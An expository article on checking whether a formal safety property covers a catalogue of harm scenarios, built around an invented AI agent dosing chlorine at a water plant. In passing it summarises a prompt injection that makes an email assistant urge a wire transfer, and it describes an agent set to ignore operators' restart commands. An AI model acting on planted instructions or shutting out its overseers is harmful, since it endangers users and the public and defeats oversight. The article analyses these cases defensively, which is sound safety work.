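# Auditing a Formal Safety Property Against a Catalogue of Harm Scenarios

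## What does it mean for a safety property to cover a harm?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as a written statement requires. The system may be a program, a computer chip, a railway signal or an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through software and machinery. The statement is often a safety property, a precise description of something bad that must never happen. Engineers want proofs for systems that can kill people because a proof covers every case the mathematics describes, not just the cases somebody tested.

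A safety property covers a harm if obeying the property would prevent that harm. Verification establishes only whether a system obeys the property. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) draws a similar distinction between failures of computer systems. Some failures come from programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In others, the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but the result may still be a disaster because the engineers misjudged what they needed or how the surroundings would behave. Better proofs of the software would not prevent failures of this second kind.

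To check coverage, an auditor tests the property against each entry in a catalogue, a list of harm scenarios that analysts have compiled beforehand. In an invented example, an AI agent runs the chlorine pump at a town's water plant. Chlorine kills pathogens, but too much of it harms the people who drink the water. The agent receives readings from a chlorine sensor at the plant's outlet and sets the pump's speed. Its engineers have proved one property, that the chlorine concentration in the water leaving the plant never exceeds 4 milligrams per litre (mg/L).

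### Models, histories and safety properties

The engineers can prove things only about a model of the plant, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Suppose their model has variables for the true chlorine concentration, the sensor reading, the pump speed, the town's demand for water and the level of pathogens. A state gives each variable a value at one moment. A history is a sequence of states that describes one complete course of events the model allows.

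In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property as a set of infinite sequences of program states. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever to make the sequence infinite. A program has the property when every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. This definition lets us treat questions about harm as questions about which sets overlap.

Only some of these sets are safety properties. If a set P is a safety property, every history outside P reaches an identifiable moment after which no continuation can belong to P. Alpern and Schneider call the bad thing that happens at this moment "irremediable". At the plant, it happens when the concentration first exceeds 4 mg/L. The agent may flush the pipes afterwards, but this does not undo the violation. A finite stretch of behaviour is therefore always enough to show that a safety property has been violated.

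The term "safety property" dates from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which distinguished safety properties from liveness properties. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport explained safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. This technical sense is narrower than the everyday one, and writers on AI do not always keep to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with mathematical guarantees, uses "safety" for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form.

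Nearly every proof also rests on assumptions about the system's surroundings or components. At the plant, the engineers assume that the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 mg/L and that the pump stops when the agent switches it off.

### Losses, hazards and scenarios

Harm also needs a careful definition. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as deaths, pollution or leaked data. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. In its example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control the release. They can't control the wind or how close the nearest city is, which affect whether the release kills anyone.

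A harm scenario is a described course of events that ends in a loss. In one scenario at the water plant, the agent runs the pump too fast, water with 10 mg/L of chlorine flows out for an hour, and residents fall ill. The model has no variables for who drinks the water, and it doesn't need them, because the worst-case clause lets the auditor follow the scenario as far as the outlet and assume that somebody drinks.

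Once somebody has named a hazard, turning it into a constraint is easy. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to invert the condition, so "water leaves the plant with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine" becomes "water never leaves the plant with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine". The engineers proved this property, but they derived it from only one of the plant's hazards.

### The four verdicts

Let M be the set of histories in the model, A the histories that meet the assumptions, P those that obey the property, and H those in which the harm scenario occurs. M must include everything the agent could physically do with the pump, even things its engineers built it not to do. If M contained only the finished agent's behaviour, the auditor could not distinguish what the property prevents from what the agent happens not to do.

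The property covers the scenario, and the verdict is "excluded", when

M∩A∩H ≠ ∅ and M∩A∩P∩H = ∅.

In words, the scenario can occur in the model under the assumptions, but only in histories that break the property.

Coverage and verification are both needed to show that the finished agent never brings about the scenario while the assumptions hold. Let B ⊆ M be the set of histories that the agent as built can produce. Verification shows that B∩A ⊆ P, so the agent obeys the property whenever the assumptions hold. Any history in B∩A∩H would therefore also lie in M∩A∩P∩H, which coverage shows is empty, so B∩A∩H is empty too.

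A scenario that misses the definition of "excluded" can miss it in three ways, which gives four verdicts in all.

| Verdict | Condition | Scenario at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | M∩A∩H ≠ ∅ and M∩A∩P∩H = ∅ | The agent overdoses the water with chlorine |
| Permitted | M∩A∩P∩H ≠ ∅ | Dosing stops and pathogens get through |
| Assumed away | H can be written down, but M∩A∩H = ∅ | The sensor reads low and the agent keeps dosing |
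| Not expressible | No set of histories in the model corresponds to the scenario | The water carries too much fluoride |

The chlorine overdose is the easy case. The pump can raise the concentration to 10 mg/L, so M∩A∩H is not empty. The concentration exceeds 4 mg/L at some point in every history in this set, so none of them belongs to P.

Suppose the agent switches the pump off at midnight and leaves it off. The concentration falls to zero, pathogens pass through the plant, and people fall ill. The sensor is accurate throughout, the pump responds correctly to commands, and the concentration stays well below 4 mg/L. This history satisfies every assumption and the property itself, so the verdict is "permitted". That verdict doesn't imply that the agent will ever do this, only that the proof gives no reason to think it won't.

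A safety property can permit harms that are ordinary and easy to formalise. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) describe an illustrative failure, modelled on documented attacks, at a financial firm whose AI assistant drafts client emails. An attacker plants an instruction in a news item. The assistant reads the item and drafts an email urging the client to wire money to the attacker's account, and a busy manager sends it. A rule allowing material from the news feed to inform a summary but not to produce recommendations for action would have blocked this. Kumar and Jha stress that the rule was expressible and enforceable, but that nobody had written it in a form the software could check.

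The faulty sensor is harder to classify. It reports 2 mg/L when the true concentration is 6, the agent keeps the pump running, and people fall ill. The proof assumes that the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 mg/L, so it does not cover this history. An auditor in a hurry might still mark the scenario "excluded", because the concentration exceeded 4 mg/L and so broke the property. If the engineers delete the assumption, the verdict does change to "excluded", but the proof fails, because an agent that has only a wrong reading cannot keep the true concentration below the limit. Deleting the assumption only moves the weakness from coverage to verification.

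Some assumptions are implicit in the model itself. If the pump equations limit output to the manufacturer's rating, no history in M contains a pump running at twice that rate, even though the model has a variable for pump speed. Such scenarios also belong under "assumed away", and it helps if the auditor copies the limit into the written list of assumptions, where somebody may question it.

Suppose the plant also adds fluoride, and the agent's software can reach the fluoride pump over the same network. The model has no variable for fluoride, so a day when the fluoride pump sticks open and a day when it works normally can have the same history of chlorine, demand and pathogens. No set of histories picks out the bad days, so there is no H to test. Someone who overlooked this and entered the empty set for H would find M∩A∩P∩H empty and might report success. This is one reason the definition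 of "excluded" also requires M∩A∩H to be non-empty.

Adding a fluoride variable would change the verdict to "permitted", since a limit on chlorine does not constrain fluoride. This is modest progress, because the gap is now visible and the engineers can write a property to close it. A verdict therefore depends on the particular combination of model, assumptions and property, and an auditor has to revisit it when any of them changes. The criterion that Dalrymple and colleagues set for models would not by itself require the fluoride variable. They want the model to include all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, and fluoride is not relevant to a specification about chlorine.

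### Properties that exclude too much

A property can easily get a perfect score on the chlorine overdose. If we replace the 4 mg/L limit with the property "the pump never runs", no history that obeys it contains an overdose. More generally, a property that forbids all action excludes every harm that requires the agent to act. A contradictory property, which no history satisfies, excludes every scenario that the model and the assumptions allow, including those with pathogens.

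In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) warns, "A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties." He is partly concerned with mistakes in translating an intention into mathematics. An engineer can accidentally disallow the behaviours in which the program would have failed, and the check then passes for the wrong reason. The *STPA Handbook* makes a similar point about hazard analysis. It does not count "aircraft in flight" as a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because a rule against it would leave no reason to build aircraft.

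A coverage audit therefore needs a check against triviality. Let U be the set of useful histories, here the ones in which the plant supplies the town with disinfected water. The auditor confirms that

M∩A∩P∩U ≠ ∅.

The same check exposes contradictory assumptions. If no history can satisfy all of them, M∩A is empty, so the agent passes verification whatever it does, and every scenario is classified as "assumed away".

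Requiring only one useful history is a weak test, though, because the property might let the plant work only on days when the town hardly needs water. A stricter auditor would ask for a useful history under every pattern of demand that the assumptions allow. Even then, the check shows only that useful behaviour is possible, and the agent may still choose to do nothing.

### Requirement, specification and domain knowledge

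The problem with the sensor arises because what people care about differs from what a machine can detect and control. Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave built a framework around this difference in the 1990s. Their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* states it most fully. Zave has summed up its lesson on requirements by calling the environment "the only thing", rather than just the most important thing.

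They separate three kinds of statement. A requirement describes the world as the customer wants the machine to make it. Domain knowledge describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, in the definition that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from the 1997 paper, also expresses a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly. Jackson confines it to the events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings, such as sensor signals and motor commands. With E for the domain knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirement, he writes the relation between them as

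E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from E and S with no further facts about the world.

His example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the software has no direct access to the car's position, only a sensor signal and a motor switch. Domain knowledge relates the signal and the switch to the car's position. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor.

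The water plant works the same way. The requirement is that the true concentration stays at or below 4 mg/L. The specification might be that whenever the reading is 3.5 or more, the pump switches off within one second and stays off until the reading falls below 3.5. The domain knowledge is that the sensor is accurate to within 0.1, that the concentration rises by at most 0.2 in a second while the pump runs, and that it does not rise while the pump is off. When the reading reaches 3.5, the true concentration is at most 3.6. It can rise to at most 3.8 in the second before the pump stops, so the requirement holds with at least 0.2 mg/L to spare.

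The split matters to an auditor because engineers can call either the requirement or the specification "safe". Suppose they had proved a statement about the machine's own signals, "the sensor reading never exceeds 4", without assuming that the sensor is accurate. The proof would be easier and rest on fewer conditions, but the property would permit the accident with the faulty sensor, in which the reading stays at 2 while the water turns harmful. Proving a property about the water would at least require the engineers to state the assumption that the sensor is accurate.

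The machine may also be unable to satisfy a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to formalise, but software can't do it with ordinary lift equipment because no signal identifies who pressed the button. Similarly, an agent with only a chlorine sensor can't ensure that "no pathogens ever leave the plant". The engineers would have to add a pathogen sensor, or use domain knowledge to find a minimum chlorine level that kills the pathogens and then write a property about that level.

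Some statements in E deserve more trust than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties, which hold because of natural laws; domain hypotheses, which may fail; and expectations, which prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce. "Chlorine does not appear from nowhere" is a domain property, "the sensor is accurate" is a hypothesis, and "a technician recalibrates the sensor every week" is an expectation. In van Lamsweerde's example, software releases a handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the reasoning that the engine speeds up when the driver presses the pedal to set off. The logic is sound, but on a hot day the air conditioning can also make the engine speed up, and the brake then releases when nobody intends to drive.

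### Harms that no safety property can state

So far we have treated H as a set of histories and considered only properties that a finite stretch of behaviour can violate, but some harms do not fit these assumptions.

A safety property cannot cover the failure ever to act. For example, suppose the agent is required to resume dosing chlorine eventually after any shutdown. Neither three days nor three years without chlorine would violate this requirement, because the agent could still resume later. The requirement is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as a property for which every finite stretch of behaviour has some continuation that complies. With a safety property, every violation has a point after which no continuation can comply.

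Engineers often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "After any shutdown, dosing resumes within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a violation can be observed as soon as the 30 minutes have passed. It is stricter than the original demand, and it is also a better rule for drinking water, because pathogens can reach consumers while dosing is off. Jackson lists commands of the form "cause this event within time t" under liveness, but by Alpern and Schneider's definition the time limit makes them safety properties. Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in theory, since a program that terminates eventually might take a billion years. He defends it on practical grounds, because proving that something happens eventually is easier than proving that it happens by a given time, and a program that never finishes cannot meet any deadline.

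Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property, defined as a set of sequences, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. An auditor can therefore split a mixed requirement into these two parts and examine each separately. Engineers who verify only the safety part have not proved the liveness part, so they have not ruled out harms that consist purely of never acting.

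Leaks of information are a deeper problem. Suppose that a plant publishes its chlorine readings on a public display, and that the agent holds a secret access code for the pumps and lets the code determine the last digit of each published figure. The display might show 2.3, then 2.7, then 2.4, just as it could at a plant with no leak. The leak is visible only by comparing this history with another that has the same weather and demand but a different code, and seeing that the displays differ. Whether the history is harmful depends on what else the system could have done, so no set H of "leaking histories" exists, even if the model has a variable for every digit involved.

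Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such requirements. An ordinary property P is a set of histories, and a system T, also a set of histories, satisfies it when T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, and T satisfies it when T is a member of that set. Their leading example is noninterference, the policy that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Hyperproperties also cover requirements that don't concern leaks. "The mean response time over all executions is under one second" is one, because a slow response in one history is tolerable if the others are quick enough.

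The difference affects whether a proof about a system's description still holds for the finished program. Engineers often verify a loose description and then tighten it into a program that does only some of what the description allowed. An ordinary property still holds after tightening, because removing histories from a compliant set leaves a compliant set. Clarkson and Schneider show that a secrecy policy can fail. Suppose a description allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the policy holds. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate tightening of that description, but it violates the policy by revealing the secret.

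Ordinary methods can handle some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a class they call k-safety, in which any violation can be exposed by comparing at most k finite stretches of behaviour, and they show that the usual style of safety proof still works for it. The engineers at the plant could put two copies of the whole system into one model, with identical inputs and different access codes. "The two displays disagree" would then be a bad event in a single history of the combined model, and the auditor could give it one of the four verdicts.

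## Where do catalogues of harm come from, and how much do they miss?

A coverage audit assesses only the scenarios that somebody thought to write down. If the catalogue for the water plant held only the chlorine overdose, an auditor could mark every scenario "excluded" while the residents still had no protection against pathogens. Analysts build catalogues from records of past incidents, from the judgement of experts and earlier writers, or from an analysis of how a particular system could fail, and each method tends to miss different harms.

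### Incidents, expert judgement and failure analysis

An advantage of incident lists is that every entry has happened or nearly happened. Road-safety researchers in the United States, for example, used crash records to build a typology of crashes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI Incident Database holds over 3,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists a taxonomy that Li and colleagues built from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and another that Stanley and Lettie built from 135 incidents with chatbots.

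Incident lists omit harms that have not happened yet, and they can never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. They also omit harms that nobody noticed. The plant that leaks its access code through the last digit of a public display would probably never appear in an incident database, because the display looks normal. Slow harms are also easy to miss, since there is no particular day on which someone would report them.

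Experts can list harms that have never occurred, but only the ones they have imagined and consider worth including. They also read each other's lists, so an omission can spread from one list to another.

In a failure analysis, analysts start from a description of the system and work out what would follow if each part malfunctioned or each safeguard failed. In STPA, one such method, they examine how each control action could become unsafe. Analysts can find harms this way that nobody has seen or written about. However, they will not consider how a part could fail if the description omits it, as when they leave the fluoride pump off their diagram of the water plant. They may also produce long chains of events with little evidence that any of them would occur.

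### Four catalogues of harm from AI

Four recent examples show how much catalogues of harm can differ. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the current MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from other people's taxonomies. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act, names risks that every signatory must assess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on AI risks for governments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how AI could contribute to human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

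| Catalogue | Method | Size | Unit of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues | Systematic review of existing taxonomies | 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks | A risk as its original authors described it |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Selection by the drafters, based on types, characteristics and sources of risk | 4 named risks | A definition of two or three sentences |
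| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues | Research synthesis with expert review | 8 risks in 3 groups | A section of several pages on the evidence |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Sienicki and Sienicki | Conceptual failure analysis | 8 pathways to 3 endpoints | A pathway from a hazard to a permanent loss |

The search behind the MIT repository found more than 17,000 documents. Slattery and colleagues kept those that classify AI risks across several fields, asked their authors for further suggestions and followed citations. One reviewer copied the risks with quotations and page numbers, and another sorted them by cause and into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

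Slattery and colleagues give a rare measure of how much a single list leaves out. In the April 2025 version of their work, which had 65 source documents, the average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest mentioned 19. Only 5% of the documents covered risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems.

Pooling the documents fills many of these gaps, but it cannot supply a risk that all of them missed, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. They also excluded taxonomies of a single field, such as healthcare, so an auditor of a water plant is unlikely to find much about chlorine. Two frameworks that describe the same harm add two entries, so the total of 1,725 is not a count of distinct harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository gained about 600 entries from nine frameworks in April 2025 and about 200 from another nine that December, but we can't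 tell from these figures how many of the harms were new.

The Code of Practice sets a minimum of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to compile a list of other risks that their model could pose, taking into account past incidents and near misses. The Code's examples of these range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. How much the catalogue omits will therefore depend on how thoroughly each company looks for other risks.

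Bengio and colleagues had a writing team of over 30 people and reviewers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Their eight risks include cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on the labour market. They covered only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had addressed. They chose this scope to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. That is a reasonable division of labour, but an auditor who used the 2026 edition as a complete catalogue would not test a property against a leak of private data.

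In what they call a failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki define three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over the future. Their eight pathways include dependence on critical infrastructure and compound failure. They consider how six barriers could fail, among them the evaluation of AI systems, their containment, and recovery after a disaster. They do not estimate a probability of extinction, and they do not follow the standard engineering procedure for failure-mode analysis, which scores how often each failure occurs and how easily people can detect it.

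Sienicki and Sienicki divide pathways that run through a catastrophe into steps. A hazardous process involving AI has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. They insist that each step needs its own argument. For instance, evidence that AI could cause a severe disruption does not establish that everyone would die, because people live in many places and some could adapt. Readers can therefore see which steps lack support, which is harder with a risk stated in one line. However, the analysis has a narrow scope, since it does not aim to cover harms that fall short of the three endpoints.

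### Turning a category into a scenario

An auditor still cannot test a property against most of these entries. To reach any of the four verdicts, the auditor needs a set H of histories in which the scenario occurs. Loss of control, for example, appears in all four catalogues in some form, and the Code of Practice describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". To decide whether a history belongs to H, the auditor would need to know which humans are meant, what they tried to do, and how many failed attempts make control unreliable.

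The description also stops before anyone gets hurt. In the *STPA Handbook*'s terms, an AI system that nobody can shut down is a hazard, and a loss may or may not follow. Catalogues often mix hazards with losses. Slattery and colleagues note that their database does not separate "poorly trained AI", which might lead to harm, from the harm itself. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that taxonomies often cover a risk's domain, causes and consequences. An auditor also needs the order of events that connects the causes to the consequences.

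The phrase "loss of control" also covers very different events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from a model rapidly copying itself out of its developer's computers to people gradually losing power. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, complains that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what the phrase means in concrete terms, even though it already appears in legislation.

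To make the entry checkable, the auditor has to write down a starting state, a sequence of events and a loss. The water plant example can be used here too.

- Starting state: the agent controls the chlorine pump and has permission to change the plant's control software. Operators can override the agent only through that software.
- Sequence: the agent switches the pump off for a repair and sets the software to ignore other commands until the repair is finished. The repair takes longer than planned. Operators see the chlorine level falling and order the pump to restart, but it stays off for six hours.
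- Loss: pathogens pass through the plant and residents fall ill.

The auditor can now mark the scenario "not expressible", because the original model has no variable for operators' commands. Once the engineers add one, the verdict becomes "permitted", because the chlorine concentration never exceeds 4 mg/L in the scenario. They could then write a new property, "the pump carries out every operator's command within ten seconds", which excludes the scenario.

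"Loss of control" should not be ticked off yet. In a second scenario, the plant relies on the agent for ten years, and everyone who knows how to run it by hand retires. The agent then begins to underdose the water, and the operators don't know what to order. The new property permits this scenario because the pump still carries out every command they give within ten seconds. Both scenarios fit the Code's description, but the property rules out only the first.

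Companies that sign the Code commit to developing scenarios for each risk they identify. But the glossary says only that a scenario is one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", and companies may decide how many to write and in how much detail. The requirements are more specific after a serious incident, when a company must report the resulting harm and the chain of events that led to it. An auditor would want the same information about possible future incidents.

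### What counts as one entry?

Rewriting categories as scenarios also exposes overlap. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository website, has separate subdomains for AI that pursues its own goals and for AI with dangerous capabilities. Both descriptions mention deception and AI systems spreading themselves, so a model that copies itself to an outside server could go under either. If an auditor counts that scenario twice, a property that rules it out will appear to solve two problems.

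A catalogue's granularity, or how finely it divides harms into entries, can distort a score even without duplicates. If a catalogue has two entries, too much chlorine and too little, the 4 mg/L property excludes only the first, so its score is 50%. Splitting "too much chlorine" into nine entries, one for each reason the pump ran too fast, raises the score to 90%, although nothing at the plant has changed. An auditor should therefore report which scenarios the property permits and treat any percentage with suspicion.

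Severity thresholds can remove entries from a catalogue before the audit begins. Under the Code of Practice, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Unsafe water in one town would probably not qualify. But a thousand towns might run the same agent with the same fault, so whoever applies the threshold needs to consider how often a small accident could repeat.

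Combined causes are harder to list. Suppose the plant has a backup chlorine pump. If the main pump fails or the backup is away for repair, the other pump still prevents harm, so neither event enters the catalogue as a harm scenario. But people fall ill when both happen on the same day. Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 24 subdomains of the MIT repository alone form 276 pairs, and its database does not record how risks interact. Under the Code, companies are asked to consider whether one risk can trigger others, which at least prompts them to look for combinations.

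### Estimating what reviewers missed

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and software engineers have applied it to inspections by treating the defects each inspector finds as a catch.

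It can be applied to a catalogue too. Suppose two reviewers list harm scenarios separately. One finds 24, the other finds 18, and 12 scenarios appear on both lists. The reviewer with 24 found 12 of the other's 18, or two thirds. If this reviewer also found two thirds of all the scenarios there are, the total must be 36. In general, when the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ scenarios with m in common, the estimate is

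N = n₁n₂/m = 24 × 18/12 = 36.

The two lists contain 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different scenarios, so about 6 remain unfound. This estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 9 scenarios in common, it would be 48 in all and 15 unfound. With 16 in common, it would be 27 in all and only 1 unfound. The overlap also depends on how specific the entries are, because somebody has to decide whether "the pump runs too fast" and "a software fault causes an overdose" are the same scenario.

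The method has a mixed record in software. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of it is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates are substantially too low. The two-reviewer example therefore shows how the arithmetic works, but it uses too few reviewers to be a good model for practice. Walia and Carver (2008), in *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates*, found that a document must contain at least 10 to 23 faults, depending on the formula, before the method is usable.

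Most early tests of capture-recapture estimates used documents whose defects the researchers already knew. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, instead used requirements documents from a university project course that were later used to build real software. Estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* also reports that estimates tend towards extreme errors in both directions. Managers in these studies wanted to know whether to inspect a document again. A rough estimate can help with that decision, but it is much weaker evidence that a catalogue is nearly complete.

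The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every scenario is about equally easy to find. If they divide the work, with one covering the chemistry and the other the computer network, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. If they work together in a workshop, nobody can tell what each would have found alone.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous, because they make a catalogue look complete. Suppose both reviewers are chemical engineers, and neither would think of another 40 scenarios, all involving cyberattacks. They still find 24 and 18 scenarios, with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 36, but the true total is now 76. Adding chemical engineers would not help. An auditor would do better to recruit somebody who knows network security, and to treat any sudden jump in new scenarios as a sign that the earlier estimate was too low.

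The source documents of the MIT repository are far from independent, so we can't treat them as dozens of reviewers and apply the same arithmetic. Slattery and colleagues found some of them by following citations from others, and authors who cite each other are likely to share ideas about which risks matter.

### Estimating what the incident record missed

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published another method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that needs only one list of incidents, sorted into types. As *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) explains, the method divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 14 of 200 incidents belong to types seen only once, then about 7% of future incidents will be of types that nobody has recorded.

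Of the 200 incidents, 14 (7%) are the only ones of their type. Each of these would have been of a new type to someone who had seen only the other 199. So if incidents keep occurring in the same way, the next one has about a 7% chance of being of a type not yet on the list.

The 7% is a share of future incidents, so we can't use it to work out how many types are missing. There could be one fairly common type that is absent from the record by chance, or a thousand very rare ones. The figure also depends on how finely analysts sort the incidents. If they describe each incident in so much detail that no two are alike, all 200 types appear once and the estimate is 100%. If they put every incident under a single type, such as "AI accident", the estimate is zero.

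*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine learning. It extends the idea from situations missing from the data to those that appear too rarely for a system to handle reliably. Engineers can use the result to decide where a system should decline to answer.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem to calculate how many driving scenarios a database needs before it probably contains every category above a chosen frequency. The calculation is simpler for a single category. If a category makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, the chance that it is absent from 3,000 independent recordings is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a category that makes up one in 10 million, getting the chance that low would take about 30 million recordings. The database may still lack categories rarer than the chosen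 frequency, and these may include some of the worst crashes.

A high coverage score can also mean less than it seems to. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports an experiment with over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, taken from recordings of highway traffic. Coverage reached 100% under certain conditions, but the metrics measure coverage only of aspects the researchers had specified, and the paper leaves the completeness of the data to future work. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, identifies a similar limitation in methods that group recordings by their features, which can cover the range of scenarios only if the list of features is complete. For example, these methods can't produce a category for icy roads if nobody recorded whether the road was icy, however much data they have.

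The main problem with using Good-Turing for catastrophes is that it counts all incidents equally, regardless of severity. The 7% of future incidents that belong to unseen types might all be minor, or one might kill more people than the other 93% combined. A catalogue could cover 99.9% of expected incidents and still omit most of the expected deaths.

The method also assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones. A new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, in which case the old record is a poor guide to how often it will cause new types of incident. Test results may not fill the gap, because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Attackers who know which attacks the defenders have listed can also break the assumption deliberately by choosing one that is missing. The chance of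 an unseen type may then be close to 100%, even though the estimate from past incidents is 7%.

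## How is a property checked scenario by scenario?

*Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, by the self-driving technology company Mobileye, audits a formal property against a published catalogue. The property is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Mobileye's researchers wrote in mathematical form. The catalogue has 37 types of crash and comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency.

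### Safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence of safety. To show that a car causes a death no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever they changed its planning software. RSS instead expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, such as not hitting anyone from behind and being careful where you can't see far.

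Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. The distance between them is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to react, and in the worst case it speeds up during that time. The minimum safe distance is

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. After that, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder. The formula assumes the front car never brakes harder than b_max.

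Take two cars that both travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it has reached 22 m/s. It needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so

d = 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so we also need to show that they can't collide earlier. Hasuo (2022) sets out the proof case by case in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so if their speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and if it is positive at both moments, the cars never touch.

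A collision also requires two cars to be close sideways, and RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when the distance is unsafe both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but the situation is not dangerous if they are far enough apart sideways.

The proper response is what a car must do once a situation becomes dangerous, and it depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car has closed in on the one ahead, it must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the distance is safe or it has stopped. It must not set off again while the situation is still dangerous. If a car has drifted towards its neighbour, it must stop moving sideways.

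These rules form a safety property in the technical sense, because a car breaks them at an identifiable moment, such as when the response time runs out and it has not braked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying the rules on a single-lane road never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. They also prove that if every road user obeys all the rules, nobody collides.

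### Rebuilding the audit

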